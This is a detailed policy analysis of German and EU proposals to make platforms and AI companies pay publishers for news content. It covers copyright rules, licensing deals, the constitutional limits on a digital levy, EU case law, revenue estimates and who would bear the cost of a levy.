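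The commission's other main demand was disclosure. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The commission wanted developers, including those outside Europe that sell in the EU, to list that content in as much detail as is technically and practically possible. Every crawler would also have to identify its company and its purpose.

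The decision begins with AI answers and the visits and revenue that publishers lose when users don't open the sources, but the commission's ideas for a new copyright rule are mostly about training. A right to be paid for training would not by itself require Google to pay for looking up and summarising an article published that morning. The general claim to payment might require that, depending on how lawmakers define the use.

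On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted, by a large majority, a resolution asking the European Commission to act on copyright and generative AI. Publishers and broadcasters welcomed its calls for effective control over content, fair payment when AI systems use that content, and enforcement of the existing rules for platforms. The resolution created no right to payment, because only the Commission can propose EU legislation.

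On 21 April the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF and the associations of newspaper publishers, magazine publishers and private broadcasters jointly demanded full control over AI companies' use of their work, disclosure of that use and appropriate payment. WDR attached the demands to its statement. These groups rarely agree, since publishers have long complained about the public broadcasters' free news sites.

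The newspaper publishers' associations BDZV and DZV.NRW asked for more in their *Stellungnahme des Bundesverbands Digitalpublisher und Zeitungsverleger* (2026), written for a hearing in the North Rhine-Westphalia parliament. They wanted AI companies to need consent in advance for every use, and they didn't want refusing it to make a newspaper harder to find. They also suggested "final offer arbitration", in which each side names a price and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. An extreme offer is likely to lose, so both sides have a reason to be moderate. Corint Media's demand for 2022 and Google's offer were more than €400 million apart, and neither would have been a sensible offer to submit under this system. The associations also asked for a digital levy, so they evidently didn't expect payment for use to be enough.

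EU law may limit how far Germany can go alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), published on 19 November, sets out his view of a Belgian law on talks between publishers and online services. He thought a state may supervise such talks and make the services hand over the information needed to work out a price, but a publisher must remain able to refuse the use or allow it for free, and neither side may be forced to sign a contract. He referred to a May 2026 judgment in a case about Meta. The Court's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-797/23* (2025) had already recorded his view in that case that support for publishers must not undermine freedom of contract.

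Arbitration might satisfy these conditions if a platform could avoid it by not using the articles, but then the platform could threaten to stop using them. An automatic right to payment that publishers could neither refuse nor waive would be even more difficult. Germany would probably need a change in EU law to introduce it, so this remedy would take longer than it appears.

In June 2026 Weimer also announced stricter rules for platforms, better protection for journalistic content and fair payment for its use, according to *beBETA 2026* (2026), a press release. But the federal justice ministry is responsible for copyright, so Weimer would have needed its help to turn that announcement into a bill.

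### Who gets a licensing deal

Some publishers already receive money from AI companies under private contracts. Axel Springer, which publishes *Bild* and *Die Welt*, signed one of the first large deals with OpenAI in December 2023. The deal let ChatGPT answer questions with summaries of Springer's articles, including some behind paywalls, and link to them. It also let OpenAI train its models on the articles. News Corp signed a contract with OpenAI in May 2024, which *The Wall Street Journal*, a News Corp paper, reported could be worth more than $250 million over five years. *Der Spiegel* joined a programme in which the AI search company Perplexity promised publishers a share of its advertising revenue.

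A deal like this can buy text for training, current articles for answers, access to paywalled articles and an end to the threat of a lawsuit. The parties seldom publish a separate price for each, so the reported totals are a poor guide to what a single article is worth.

The known deals are mostly with large publishers and famous titles. An AI company gets a lot of well-known material from one negotiation with Springer but very little from one with a local weekly, even though the legal fees may be almost as high. The BDZV represents 286 daily and 13 weekly newspapers. If each had to negotiate with just five AI companies, that would make 1,495 contracts, before counting magazines, broadcasters and online-only news sites. According to Schrepel, the Advocate General also acknowledged the high cost of individual licensing and thought a standard tariff might be better where that cost is high.

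Musicians are better organised than publishers. GEMA can offer an AI company one licence for a huge repertoire, and has had a licensing model for AI since late 2024. German publishers also have collecting societies, but the largest publishers can often get a better deal alone, and each one that does makes the collective offer less valuable. Google's separate News Showcase contracts had a similar effect.

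Journalists can also lose out, because when a publisher sells access to its archive, the people who wrote the articles don't necessarily have a say or get a share. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, warned in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision in the Like Company case could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" dominated by non-European multinationals, without resolving whether creators consent or how revenue is distributed. Expensive licences could help those multinationals dominate because Google can afford them more easily than a European start-up can.

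### Licence or levy

Under a licence, an AI company pays the owner of the work it used. A levy can also fund newsrooms whose work no AI company has used, but then a public body, or one set up by law, has to decide who gets the money.

Suppose AI companies pay €10 million a year and only three news organisations are eligible. The first method splits the money according to how often AI answers use each organisation's articles. The second splits it according to how many journalists each employs, which is one way to distribute a levy. All the figures are invented.

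| | Share of uses | Journalists | Payment by use | Payment by journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National news site | 90% | 300 | €9,000,000 | €7,500,000 |
| Regional newspaper | 9.9% | 90 | €990,000 | €2,250,000 |
| Local news site | 0.1% | 10 | €10,000 | €250,000 |

For the local site, €10,000 would pay for some freelance articles, while €250,000 could pay for three or four reporters. The smaller amount is fair if the aim is to compensate the site for the use of its work, but it would do almost nothing to put a reporter in council meetings.

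A levy and a right to payment for use would also benefit different organisations. Public broadcasters' news is free, plentiful and useful to a chatbot, so ARD could earn a lot from a right to payment for use, as WDR's proposal implies. The Bundesrat wanted a levy to benefit private broadcasters and publishers. Copyright fees would also go to foreign newspapers whose articles a chatbot used to answer a German user's question, while the politicians who support a levy want to spend it on media in Germany.

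Each method requires information that is hard to get. Paying by use requires knowing which articles the AI systems used and how often. The AI companies hold those records and have an interest in hiding them, but lawmakers can require disclosure and audits. Paying by journalists requires deciding who counts as one, and whether a free advertising paper with two editors qualifies. This information is easier to obtain, but collecting it raises the question of independence from the state, because a public body that defines journalism can exclude its critics.

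Lawmakers could introduce both, as the BDZV wants, though a company that already pays for licences would object to paying twice. In December 2024 the Australian government proposed a charge on large platforms that falls when they sign deals with news publishers. A German version would give Google a reason to negotiate even with publishers it does not need. But unless the law also required deals with small publishers, Google could reduce its charge most easily by signing a few large contracts, each of which would leave less levy revenue for local papers without one.

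## Tax, special levy or media law: what a levy could legally be

A German levy on platforms could be a tax, a special levy or a duty under the states' media law. A tax is probably the easiest to defend, if the federal parliament can fit it into one of the kinds of tax listed in the Basic Law. A special levy has to benefit the companies that pay it, which would be hard to show for most platforms but easier for services that generate AI answers from news articles. Putting the levy into a state treaty would not avoid this requirement. EU law allows a charge that falls mostly on American companies, but almost certainly not one that names them.

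### A tax has to fit the constitution's list

A levy could still be a tax if its revenue were reserved for media, and parliament may earmark tax revenue this way, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Abgabe für Online-Plattformen* (2025). The Constitutional Court would object only if earmarking tied up an indefensible share of the state's revenue, and a media levy would be far too small for that. The earmark would be politically weak, because a later parliament could lift it by a simple majority.

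It is less clear that the federal parliament may introduce such a tax. Article 105 of the Basic Law sets out who may pass tax laws, and Article 106 lists the kinds of tax and who receives the revenue from each. The federal parliament may legislate on a listed tax if the federal government receives at least part of the revenue, or if the country needs a uniform rule.

From 2011 to 2016 the operators of nuclear power stations paid a federal tax on their fuel, which raised €6.285 billion. Parliament had called it a consumption tax, one of the kinds listed in Article 106 of the Basic Law. In April 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court (2017) held that a consumption tax must fall on private spending, whereas nuclear fuel is a means of production. It also held that neither the federal parliament nor the states may invent kinds of tax that Article 106 does not mention, because it would then be unclear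 which level of government owned the revenue, and taxpayers would have no protection against an unpredictable variety of taxes. The court declared the tax void from the beginning, and the federal government had to repay the money.

Two of the judges, Huber and Müller, agreed that the tax was void, but only because the Bundesrat had not consented to it. They took the minority view that parliament may create new kinds of tax if the Bundesrat consents, as it might well have done for a digital tax.

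Parliament has a lot of freedom within the kinds of tax listed in Article 106 of the Basic Law. For example, the tax on airline passengers that began in 2011 fits the article's category of taxes on motorised transport, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld it (*Application for judicial review of Air Travel Tax Act unsuccessful*, 2014).

A tax on online advertising does not fit any category on the list as clearly. A bakery that buys an advertisement on Google is paying for a means of production, like a power station buying fuel, so the levy would probably not qualify as a consumption tax. It might count as a tax on transactions, like the one on property sales, but the revenue from most such taxes belongs to the states. Corporation tax is also on the list, but it applies to profit, and Weimer wanted a levy on revenue.

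The federal parliament could also add a surcharge to corporation tax. The federal government would keep all the proceeds and would not need the Bundesrat's consent, but it would have to show that it needs more money, and the surcharge would have to stay small. A company that declares €100 million of profit in Germany owes €15 million in corporation tax. A surcharge of 5.5 per cent, a rate that legal scholars accept, would add €825,000. The surcharge would not resolve the original complaint, because a platform that declares hardly any profit in Germany would still pay hardly anything.

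A two-thirds majority in both chambers could add a digital tax to Article 106. The amendment would have to come before the tax, because the court ruled that parliament cannot pass a new kind of tax first and amend the constitution afterwards.

### A special levy has to benefit those who pay it

The Bundesrat preferred a special levy, which does not need a place in Article 106. The Constitutional Court treats such levies as a rare exception, however, and has set conditions for them:

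- Parliament must pursue a purpose beyond raising money.
- The payers must form a homogeneous group, with interests or features that already set them apart from everyone else.
- They must have a special responsibility for the purpose, which means that they are evidently closer to it than any other group or taxpayers in general. Parliament cannot create this responsibility through the levy.
- The money must benefit the group, though an indirect benefit is enough and others may benefit too.
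- Parliament must document the levy in its budget papers and regularly review whether it is still justified.

The best precedent is the film levy, which the court upheld on 28 January 2014. Cinemas, video companies and television companies pay it to support German films. *FFG Film Levy Consistent With Constitution* (Zur, 2014) reports that the court considered these competitors a homogeneous group because they all had an interest in the success of German film. Companies that sold only film music or merchandise did not have to pay, because they used only part of a film.

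*Die Belastung von Internetanbietern und Betreibern von Fernsehplattformen mit einer Filmförderungsabgabe* emphasises that when a levy makes an industry pay for its own support, the court requires the benefit to the payers to be "evident". Paul Kirchhof, a former judge of the court, and Kreuter-Kirchhof wrote this 2016 opinion for three industry associations, including Bitkom. The court's evidence included German films' share of cinema audiences, which ranged from 11.9 per cent (2002) to 27.4 per cent (2009). Cinemas chose to show these films and earned money from them.

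Most platforms don't depend on journalism in this way. Google sells advertising on searches for shoes and hotels as well as news. Meta seems to depend on journalism even less, since in 2023 it removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers under a new law. Zalando, an online retailer that counts as a very large platform under EU law, has no more responsibility for local journalism than an ordinary shop does.

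A levy on AI services that answer questions about the news, with the proceeds going to newsrooms, would probably have a better chance in court than one on all large platforms. Kirchhof and Kreuter-Kirchhof thought that internet providers and cable companies should not pay the film levy, because they carry data whatever it contains and do not earn more when German films get better. Neither reason applies to an AI news service, which selects and rewrites articles and cannot report on a council meeting that no reporter covered. A levy on such services would also give legal meaning to the coalition's phrase about platforms that "use media content".

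But parliament would then have to include every group that is equally closely connected to the levy's purpose. The Bundesrat wanted to exempt start-ups and small platforms, some of which also generate answers from news articles. In the film case, the court accepted exceptions where a charge would have defeated the levy's aim or cost too much to collect. Those reasons might justify exempting a company with five employees, but they apply less clearly to one with 500.

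Supporters could argue instead that AI companies should pay for the damage they do, as with some environmental levies. But such a levy could hardly make the companies pay for all of publishers' losses, because AI answers account for only part of them.

How the money is spent also matters. In November 2025, Weimer planned to reserve it for the media and creative sector, according to Bitkom (2025). A search engine gains something from better local reporting but very little from a new computer game, so each additional beneficiary weakens the case. BVDW, another digital industry association, doubts in its *Positionspapier zur Einführung einer Digitalabgabe* (2026) that platforms have a special responsibility for the media or would benefit from the spending. BVDW opposes the levy, but its doubts follow fairly directly from the court's conditions.

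The Bundesrat may also have weakened the case for its preferred form, a special levy, when it dropped Schleswig-Holstein's special fund. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste list the lack of a separate fund, a time limit or a defined funding need as signs that a charge is not a special levy. If the court treated the levy as a tax, Article 106 would apply.

Finally, the federal parliament needs authority over the subject. It based the film levy on its power over economic affairs, although culture belongs mainly to the states. The court accepted this because the film law mainly supported an industry and most of the funding depended on commercial success. Schweitzer called the digital levy a matter of democracy and media freedom. That is a good political argument, but it makes a federal law harder to justify. The government would have to present local newspapers mainly as businesses. It could also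 invoke the federal power to prevent the abuse of economic power, but the Wissenschaftliche Dienste doubt that a levy is similar enough to cartel bans or merger control.

### State media law does not avoid the test

Liminski's comparison with large private broadcasters would place the levy under media law, which is the states' responsibility. That would answer the objection about federal powers, but the conditions for a special levy apply to the states too.

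Broadcasters' duty to carry regional programmes is a poor precedent for a payment to other media, because it shapes the broadcaster's own service. The closest equivalent for Google would be a duty to display local journalism prominently and pay for what it displays. A similar dispute concerns a planned federal law that would make streaming services invest in European productions. The legal scholar Lüdemann, whom the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages cite, argues that this investment duty, unlike the film levy, influences what the services offer. If so, the states could more easily claim authority over a duty to carry local journalism than the federal parliament could. But a duty to carry local journalism might force Google into contracts with publishers, and the Advocate General thought EU law forbids forcing such contracts.

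The states already impose a large media charge, the household contribution for public broadcasting. According to a conference report by the Institute of European Media Law, EMR (2019), the Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) held in 2018 that this was not a tax because people pay for an individual advantage, the opportunity to receive the programmes, and not for the benefit to society. The court also allowed a separate charge on business premises and on vehicles used for business (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2018).

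Platforms also benefit from journalism, but most of the articles belong to private publishers. Payment for using them would be a licence fee, and Kirchhof and Kreuter-Kirchhof argue that owing such a fee does not make a company responsible for financing an industry. The comparison works better for texts by ARD and ZDF, because the public contribution pays for them. But then the money ought to go to the public broadcasters, which the Bundesrat had left out.

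### What EU law allows

Hungary taxed the turnover of telecommunications companies and retailers at rates that rose with their turnover. In the years in dispute, every company that paid only the zero rate was Hungarian-owned, while most of those in the higher bands were foreign-owned. Vodafone and Tesco complained of discrimination, but the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against them on 3 March 2020 (*The special taxes levied in Hungary on the turnover of telecommunications operators*, 2020). The judges considered turnover a neutral criterion and a reasonable indicator of a company's ability to pay. Foreign companies paid most of the tax because they dominated the market.

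American companies have a similar position in German online advertising, so a levy would not be discriminatory merely because they paid most of it. The judges also held that the Hungarian tax Vodafone paid was not a forbidden second value-added tax, because Hungary did not charge it at every stage of production and distribution and companies could not deduct tax paid at earlier stages.

However, the threshold in Weimer's Austrian model could cause legal problems. The taxes in the Vodafone and Tesco cases counted only a company's own turnover in Hungary. According to WTS Global's *The ECJ rules in favour of Hungarian progressive turnover taxes* (2020), this distinguished them from the tax in the earlier Hervis case, which added together the turnover of affiliated companies and so put members of large foreign groups at a disadvantage. Austria's €750 million threshold also counts a whole group's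 worldwide revenue. If Germany copied it, a foreign group with €30 million of advertising revenue in Germany could owe the tax while a purely German company with the same revenue owed nothing. A threshold based only on German revenue would be safer.

A law that named US and Chinese companies would be much riskier. Google and Meta serve Europe largely through Irish companies, which can rely on EU law like any other Irish company. The judges upheld the Hungarian taxes partly because the taxes applied regardless of where a company had its seat. German law raises a further objection, because a French AI company that uses the same articles is as closely connected to the purpose of a special levy as an American one. Parliament can set a high threshold that mostly American companies exceed today, but it cannot promise European companies that they will never have to pay. BVDW expects a levy with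 neutral criteria to affect more European companies over time.

Germany could also require foreign companies to register for the tax. In a third judgment of 3 March 2020, the Court of Justice allowed Hungary to give Google Ireland 15 days to register, but rejected fines that grew exponentially each day.

Under the EU's E-Commerce Directive, an online service is subject mainly to the law of the country where its provider is based, and other member states may restrict it only under narrow conditions. BVDW argues that a national levy would conflict with this rule. It does not mention that the directive exempts taxation, so the objection probably doesn't apply to a tax. The objection is stronger against a special levy or a duty under media law. In November 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that Austria could not impose general duties on platforms based in other member states, in a case brought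 by the Irish companies of Google, Meta and TikTok.

The film levy is only a limited precedent for a digital levy. Germany extended it to streaming services based abroad, and Netflix challenged this in the EU courts. According to the internet industry association eco, the judges rejected the case as inadmissible, so they did not decide whether the charge was lawful. Since 2018, EU media law has expressly allowed member states to charge foreign video services in this way, but it contains no such permission for search engines or chatbots.

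Money for selected publishers would normally be state aid, which needs the European Commission's approval. The Commission has repeatedly approved German film funding as support for culture, each time for a limited number of years, and local journalism might qualify on similar grounds. Earmarking the levy would add a legal risk, because a tax comes under the state aid rules if the law ties its revenue to the aid. Vodafone and Tesco could not use those rules to challenge their Hungarian taxes because the revenue went into the general budget. Google could try to use them against a levy reserved for media, and a mistake in the funding rules might then endanger the levy itself. Paying the money into the general budget would avoid this risk, but publishers could not count on a share of it each year.

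Exempting smaller companies is less of a problem. The Commission objected to the progressive rates of Hungary's advertising tax as unlawful state aid but lost its appeal at the Court of Justice, according to International Tax Review's *CJEU decision could greenlight turnover taxes*.

### Who may hand out the money

The most detailed proposal so far is the Greens' Bundestag motion of 23 June 2026, *Unabhängige Medien fördern* (Lührmann, Tesfaiesus and colleagues, printed paper 21/6657). The motion calls for a tax on large platforms' online advertising revenue. Part of the proceeds would go into an "Independent Media Fund", which a new Agency for Digital Media would run at arm's length from the state.

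The fund would have three programmes. The first would permanently support local newsrooms. The second would help media companies develop new business models, with funding that decreased as they became viable. The third would pay for open-source social networks and servers in Europe. This third programme would be much easier to finance from a tax than from a levy, because it would be hard to argue that Meta benefits from a levy that funds its competitors.

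The Greens rule out any assessment of local newsrooms' content. They suggest counting professionally trained journalists, measuring the share of current local reporting, and checking whether a newsroom belongs to a self-regulatory body such as the press council. Smaller organisations would receive proportionally more.

Suppose the fund paid €20,000 a year for each of a company's first ten journalists, €10,000 for each of the next 40 and €5,000 for each one after that. These rates are invented. A newsroom of eight would receive €160,000, or €20,000 per journalist, and one of 100 would receive €850,000, or €8,500 per journalist. But the larger publisher could collect €2 million by splitting into ten companies of ten journalists each, so the law would have to count all of a group's journalists together.

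The other criteria leave more room for influence. Someone has to decide whether a report on a national party's rally in the town is local. Requiring press council membership would exclude a newspaper that rejects the council's code, even if it employed twenty reporters. The Greens would also favour publishers whose advertising is based on the content of a page rather than data about the reader. That may be good for privacy, but it uses press funding to pursue an unrelated policy. The innovation programme would be even harder to run by formula, because someone has to choose between applications.

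The Constitutional Court has accepted such choices in film funding. In 2014 it approved an expert commission that selected films for support, although the commission had weaker democratic legitimacy than an ordinary authority. But newspapers report on the governments that would set up the fund, so the court would probably want stronger safeguards for newspapers.

The Greens say little in their motion about how they would keep the agency independent. Its members would include representatives of the state media authorities, which already work at arm's length from government, and staff of the Digital Services Coordinator, the federal office that supervises platforms under EU law. The Greens do not say who else would belong to it, who would appoint the members or how many could come from government. In 2014 the court limited politicians and others close to the state to one third of the seats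 on the supervisory bodies of the public broadcaster ZDF. A similar limit would be a sensible minimum here. Lawmakers would also need a constitutional basis for the mixed membership, because federal and state authorities generally may not administer a task jointly without one.

Control over the fund's total budget matters as much as control over individual grants. The motion does not fix the share of the tax that would go to the fund, so a government annoyed by how the media covered it could cut the budget without changing the grant criteria. A percentage written into the law would make that harder, though parliament could still change it.

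A cut in value-added tax would not need an agency. In February 2026 the BDZV again asked for a zero rate, as well as a levy on the largest platforms, arguing partly that the levy would increase state revenue. The Greens consider a tax cut wasteful, as Wellbrock and colleagues did, and would rather fund local newsrooms directly.

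## How much a levy would raise, and who would bear it

A 5 per cent levy on online advertising would probably raise between €700 million and €1.3 billion a year in Germany, judging by Austria's experience and the size of the German market. Google and Meta would pay most of it, but advertisers would bear part of the cost. Schweitzer was largely right that the big American companies pay little tax on what they earn in Germany. An advertising levy would still miss much of the AI use he complained about, because a company that sells only AI subscriptions would owe nothing.

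### What Austria collects

Austria's 5 per cent tax, the model for Weimer's plan, covers only online advertising. It leaves out cloud services, subscriptions and the commissions that Amazon charges its sellers.

Austria's digital tax raised about €137 million in 2025, according to MeinBezirk's *Digitalsteuer bringt dem Finanzminister viel mehr als gedacht* (2026). The finance minister budgeted €140 million for 2026, but by September the tax had brought in €21 million more than in the same months of the previous year. If that lead stays the same, the total for 2026 will be about €158 million.

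The money goes into the state budget, so the finance ministry gains from advertisers' move to the platforms, which is hurting the media. Over the same months, that move reduced revenue from Austria's older tax on print, poster and broadcast advertising by almost €2.5 million.

Austria's private broadcasters want the state to return the revenue from both taxes to the media. *Next Level Medienpolitik*, a paper by their association, the Verband Österreichischer Privatsender, puts public support for newspapers, private broadcasters and community stations at about €75 million a year, compared with €732 million for the public broadcaster ORF. The online advertising tax raises nearly twice as much as all media outside ORF receive in public support.

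The broadcasters also estimate that over €2.7 billion a year, about two thirds of Austrian advertising spending, goes to global platforms. At 5 per cent, tax revenue of €137 million implies €2.74 billion of taxable advertising, which is close to the broadcasters' figure. But they may have calculated their estimate from the tax revenue, in which case the match doesn't confirm it.

### From Austria to Germany

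The best-known German estimate comes from *Die Digitalabgabe* (Trautvetter 2025), a paper for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to the SPD. Trautvetter also coordinates the Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit, which campaigns for higher taxes on large companies. He scaled Austrian revenue of about €100 million up to the German advertising market and estimated that a levy would raise just under €1 billion a year at 5 per cent and almost €2 billion at 10 per cent.

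The €100 million is out of date. Scaling up the 2025 figure in the same way gives about €1.3 billion at 5 per cent.

However, the same paper cites an advertising industry estimate that implies a much lower yield. It puts revenue from all digital advertising in Germany at about €14 billion in 2024. A 5 per cent levy on that would raise €700 million, even if every seller of advertising paid, however small. Raising €1 billion at that rate would require €20 billion of taxable advertising. Either the industry estimate leaves out much of what the platforms earn, or the German market for platform advertising is well under ten times the size of Austria's.

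| Method | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Trautvetter's estimate, from Austrian revenue of about €100 million | just under €1 billion | almost €2 billion |
| The same scaling, from Austrian revenue of €137 million in 2025 | about €1.3 billion | about €2.6 billion |
| Whole German digital advertising market in 2024, no exemptions | €0.7 billion | €1.4 billion |

The last row is a ceiling for 2024, although the market has probably grown since. All three rows assume that advertisers would buy as much as before. That assumption is fairly safe at 5 per cent but weaker at 10. A 10 per cent levy would be higher than any of the digital taxes Trautvetter lists for EU countries, which range from 1.5 per cent in Poland to 7.5 per cent in Hungary.

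Weimer's promise of "billions" thus depends on his 10 per cent rate and the more generous method. At 5 per cent, the levy would, by the lowest estimate, raise just about enough to pay for a zero rate of value-added tax on newspapers and magazines, whose cost the coalition's negotiators had put at €700 million a year. That would leave nothing for a fund for local newsrooms.

Australia made Google and Meta negotiate with publishers instead of taxing them. Trautvetter puts the payments at over €100 million, about what Austria was collecting from its tax at the time, although the Australian advertising market is roughly three times as large. The Austrian tax therefore raised much more relative to the size of the market, but the revenue went to the finance ministry, whereas the Australian payments went to news organisations.

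A European tax could also leave German publishers with nothing. The 3 per cent digital tax that EU governments proposed in November 2026 would raise about €5 billion a year for the EU's own budget, according to *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* (Rudl, 2026).

### The surcharge on the advertiser's bill

Pass-through is the share of a tax that a company recovers from its customers through higher prices. Google adds a separate fee for digital taxes to its advertising bills, and Amazon charges a similar fee.

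Meta took longer to start charging advertisers for digital taxes. In 2020 Facebook announced that it would not pass on Britain's digital tax, and Trautvetter still cited this in 2025 as evidence that platforms sometimes bear such taxes themselves. That example is now out of date, because Meta told advertisers in March 2026 that it would charge them "location fees" from 1 July, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Hikes Fees for Advertisers to Cover Europe’s Digital Taxes* (2026).

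The fee depends on where people see the advertisement. It is 5 per cent in Austria, 3 per cent in France, Italy and Spain, and 2 per cent in Britain, Social Media Today reports. A Bavarian hotel that spends €1,000 on Facebook advertisements shown to skiers in Austria therefore pays €1,050, although Germany has no such tax.

Platforms can still bear part of a digital tax when they pass it on to advertisers as a surcharge. Many advertisers have a fixed budget, so a surcharge leaves them less to spend on the ads themselves, and Google sells most of its search advertising by auction, where advertisers can lower their bids to offset it. EMARKETER's *Meta passes ‘location fees’ onto businesses, raising ad costs across Europe* concludes that advertisers, not platforms, now bear digital taxes, but this assumes that advertisers pay the surcharge on top of what they spent before.

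Suppose a bakery has €1,000 a month for Google advertisements, including a 5 per cent surcharge. It can bid with about €952, and the other €48 goes on the surcharge. If all its competitors cut their bids in the same way, auction prices fall by about 5 per cent and €952 buys roughly as many clicks as €1,000 did before, so the bakery loses almost nothing. Google passes the €48 to the tax office and earns €48 less from the auction, so it bears the tax even if the surcharge appears on the bakery's bill. If advertisers instead keep their bids unchanged and pay the surcharge on top, they bear it all. The real outcome probably lies in between and depends on how easily advertisers can do without Google.

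There is little direct evidence of who bears the cost of digital taxes. Trautvetter cites a 2021 survey in which 42 per cent of companies said they passed digital taxes on to business partners, while 28 per cent bore the cost themselves. He also cites a forecast, in a report for the US Congress, that customers would bear most of the cost. The most detailed study he found, by Langenmayr and Muddasani, concerned Amazon's marketplace. Amazon passed a large part of the taxes on to its sellers, who passed it on to shoppers, though not in every country and not for books with a fixed price. But Amazon sets its own marketplace fees, so the result is weak evidence about advertising that a platform sells by auction.

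Platforms could also withdraw a service. Trautvetter mentions that Google closed Google News in Spain in 2014, but the Spanish law charged for showing excerpts from the press, so Google could avoid the charge by closing that one service. To avoid a tax on advertising, Google would have to stop selling advertisements in Germany, which is hardly plausible if the tax is 5 per cent.

### Do the companies pay "very little" tax?

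Schweitzer said that the technology companies generally pay very little tax. The published rates differ a lot depending on the country and the method:

| Companies | Where and when | Tax as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Netflix | Worldwide, 2016 to 2025 | 16.5% |
| The same six | Worldwide, 2025 | 12.3% |
| The same without Netflix | Worldwide, 2025, adjusted for one-off effects | 16% |
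| The same without Netflix | Germany, 2025, estimate | 3.2% |
| Companies in Germany generally | Germany | just under 27% |

The first two rows come from the Fair Tax Foundation's *The Silicon Six and their widening $300bn global tax gap* (2026). The foundation, a British campaign group, compared the income tax that the companies paid in cash with the profits in their accounts. Corporate tax rates worldwide averaged 26.6 per cent over the same ten years. Meta had the lowest rate of the six from 2023 to 2025, at 12.1 per cent, and its rate in 2025 was 8.8 per cent.

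The ten-year figure is a better guide than the 2025 rate, which is so low partly because the United States lets companies write off data centres very quickly (Turki, 2026, *While Germany waits, big tech's tax gap grows*). A fast write-off lowers a company's tax at first but leaves less to deduct later, so companies are only postponing some of the missing tax.

The figure that best supports Schweitzer is the 3.2 per cent tax rate that the five companies paid on their profits in Germany. *Jahrbuch Steuergerechtigkeit 2026* (Trautvetter, Jirmann and Alka, 2026), produced for the Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit, estimated that they paid €640 million on about €20 billion of profit. The normal German rate of about 30 per cent would have come to €6 billion.

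Trautvetter and colleagues estimated the €20 billion of German profit from Germany's share of the companies' revenue and staff; the companies did not declare that much there. If the companies paid the normal rate on the profit they declared, €640 million of tax corresponds to a little over €2 billion of profit, about a tenth of the estimate. The dispute is therefore more about where the profit belongs than about the tax rate. Current tax rules let a company book much of it in the country where its software and brand are owned. The campaigners think it should count where the customers are.

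A Bundestag (2026) paper of 14 April describes how companies usually shift profit out of Germany. The German subsidiary pays a part of the group based in a country with much lower taxes for licences, patents or brands, and these payments reduce its German profit. The paper therefore argues for taxing revenue, which is harder to move.

The same pattern can occur even when a company pays a lot of tax. *So viele Steuern zahlte Microsoft im Vorjahr in EU* (Kronen Zeitung, 2026) reports that Microsoft paid $6.3 billion (about €5.5 billion) in tax in the EU in the previous year. That is not "very little", but Turki reports that Microsoft and Apple each declared around 90 per cent of their EU taxes in Ireland in 2025. That would leave roughly €550 million of Microsoft's tax for the other 26 countries combined.

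The comparison figure of just under 27 per cent for companies in Germany comes from a study for INSM (2026), an employer-funded lobby group that wants lower business taxes and so has an interest in a high number. Effective tax rates also depend heavily on the calculation method, but the gap is too wide for the method alone to explain. Schweitzer's claim is fair for the large American companies' business in Germany but somewhat exaggerated for their business worldwide. None of these figures covers a Chinese company or one that sells mainly AI.

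### Would a levy close the gap?

Trautvetter's paper for the Ebert Foundation gives an example of how a levy would affect a company's total tax. The company makes €50 of profit on €100 of revenue and pays tax of about 15 per cent. Trautvetter calculates that adding a 10 per cent levy on revenue would raise the total tax to half the profit. He seems to have counted €15 of existing tax, but 15 per cent of a €50 profit is €7.50. With the €10 levy, the total is €17.50, or 35 per cent of profit. A 5 per cent levy would make the total €12.50, or 25 per cent.

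For a company this profitable, a 5 per cent levy would raise the tax burden to roughly that of other companies in Germany, if it bore the levy itself. The levy would take a much larger share of profit from a company with a thin margin. The BVDW repeats this old objection to taxing revenue in its September 2026 paper.

A levy that raised €1 billion would cover less than a fifth of the German tax gap of more than €5 billion that the campaigners' figures imply. The companies paying it would also differ from those that account for the gap. Advertising brings in almost all of Meta's revenue and about 80 per cent of Alphabet's, but less than 10 per cent of Amazon's, by Trautvetter's figures. Apple and Microsoft would owe little or nothing if the levy were charged on advertising revenue. In France, Google and Meta pay an estimated 75 per cent of the digital tax.

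### Three companies, two kinds of levy

The choice of base matters even more for AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that three companies offer AI answers in Germany and all are large enough worldwide for a levy to apply. Firm A runs a search engine with AI answers and earns €5 billion a year from German advertising and €200 million from AI subscriptions. Firm B offers only a chatbot, which brings in €300 million from subscriptions. Firm C gives its model away and earns nothing in Germany.

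| | German advertising revenue | German AI subscriptions | 5% on advertising | 10% on all digital revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | €5 billion | €200 million | €250 million | €520 million |
| Firm B | none | €300 million | nothing | €30 million |
| Firm C | none | none | nothing | nothing |

If the levy is charged on advertising, firm B owes nothing. Firm A owes €250 million, and would owe the same if it switched off its AI answers and sold as many advertisements as before. The levy taxes advertisements next to an AI answer in the same way as advertisements next to the results of a search for shoes.

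An Austrian-style tax would apply to Firm B if it started to show advertisements. Firm B would owe €5 million for every €100 million it earned from them in Germany. If chatbots come to depend on advertising as search engines do, the tax could therefore cover more of the AI industry over time without a change in the law.

The broader base covers firm B immediately but still has little to do with journalism. Only €20 million of firm A's €520 million comes from its AI subscriptions. A levy on AI subscriptions alone would give an even stranger result. Firm A would owe €20 million and firm B €30 million, although the free answers in A's search engine might well reach many more readers.

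A motion in the Bundestag comes close to the last column. It calls for a 10 per cent levy on German digital revenue, including revenue from cloud infrastructure and trade in user data. The levy would apply to companies with at least €750 million of revenue worldwide and €50 million of taxable digital revenue in Germany. Cloud services have no particular connection with news, so the motion makes more sense as a way to tax technology companies than as payment for the use of articles.

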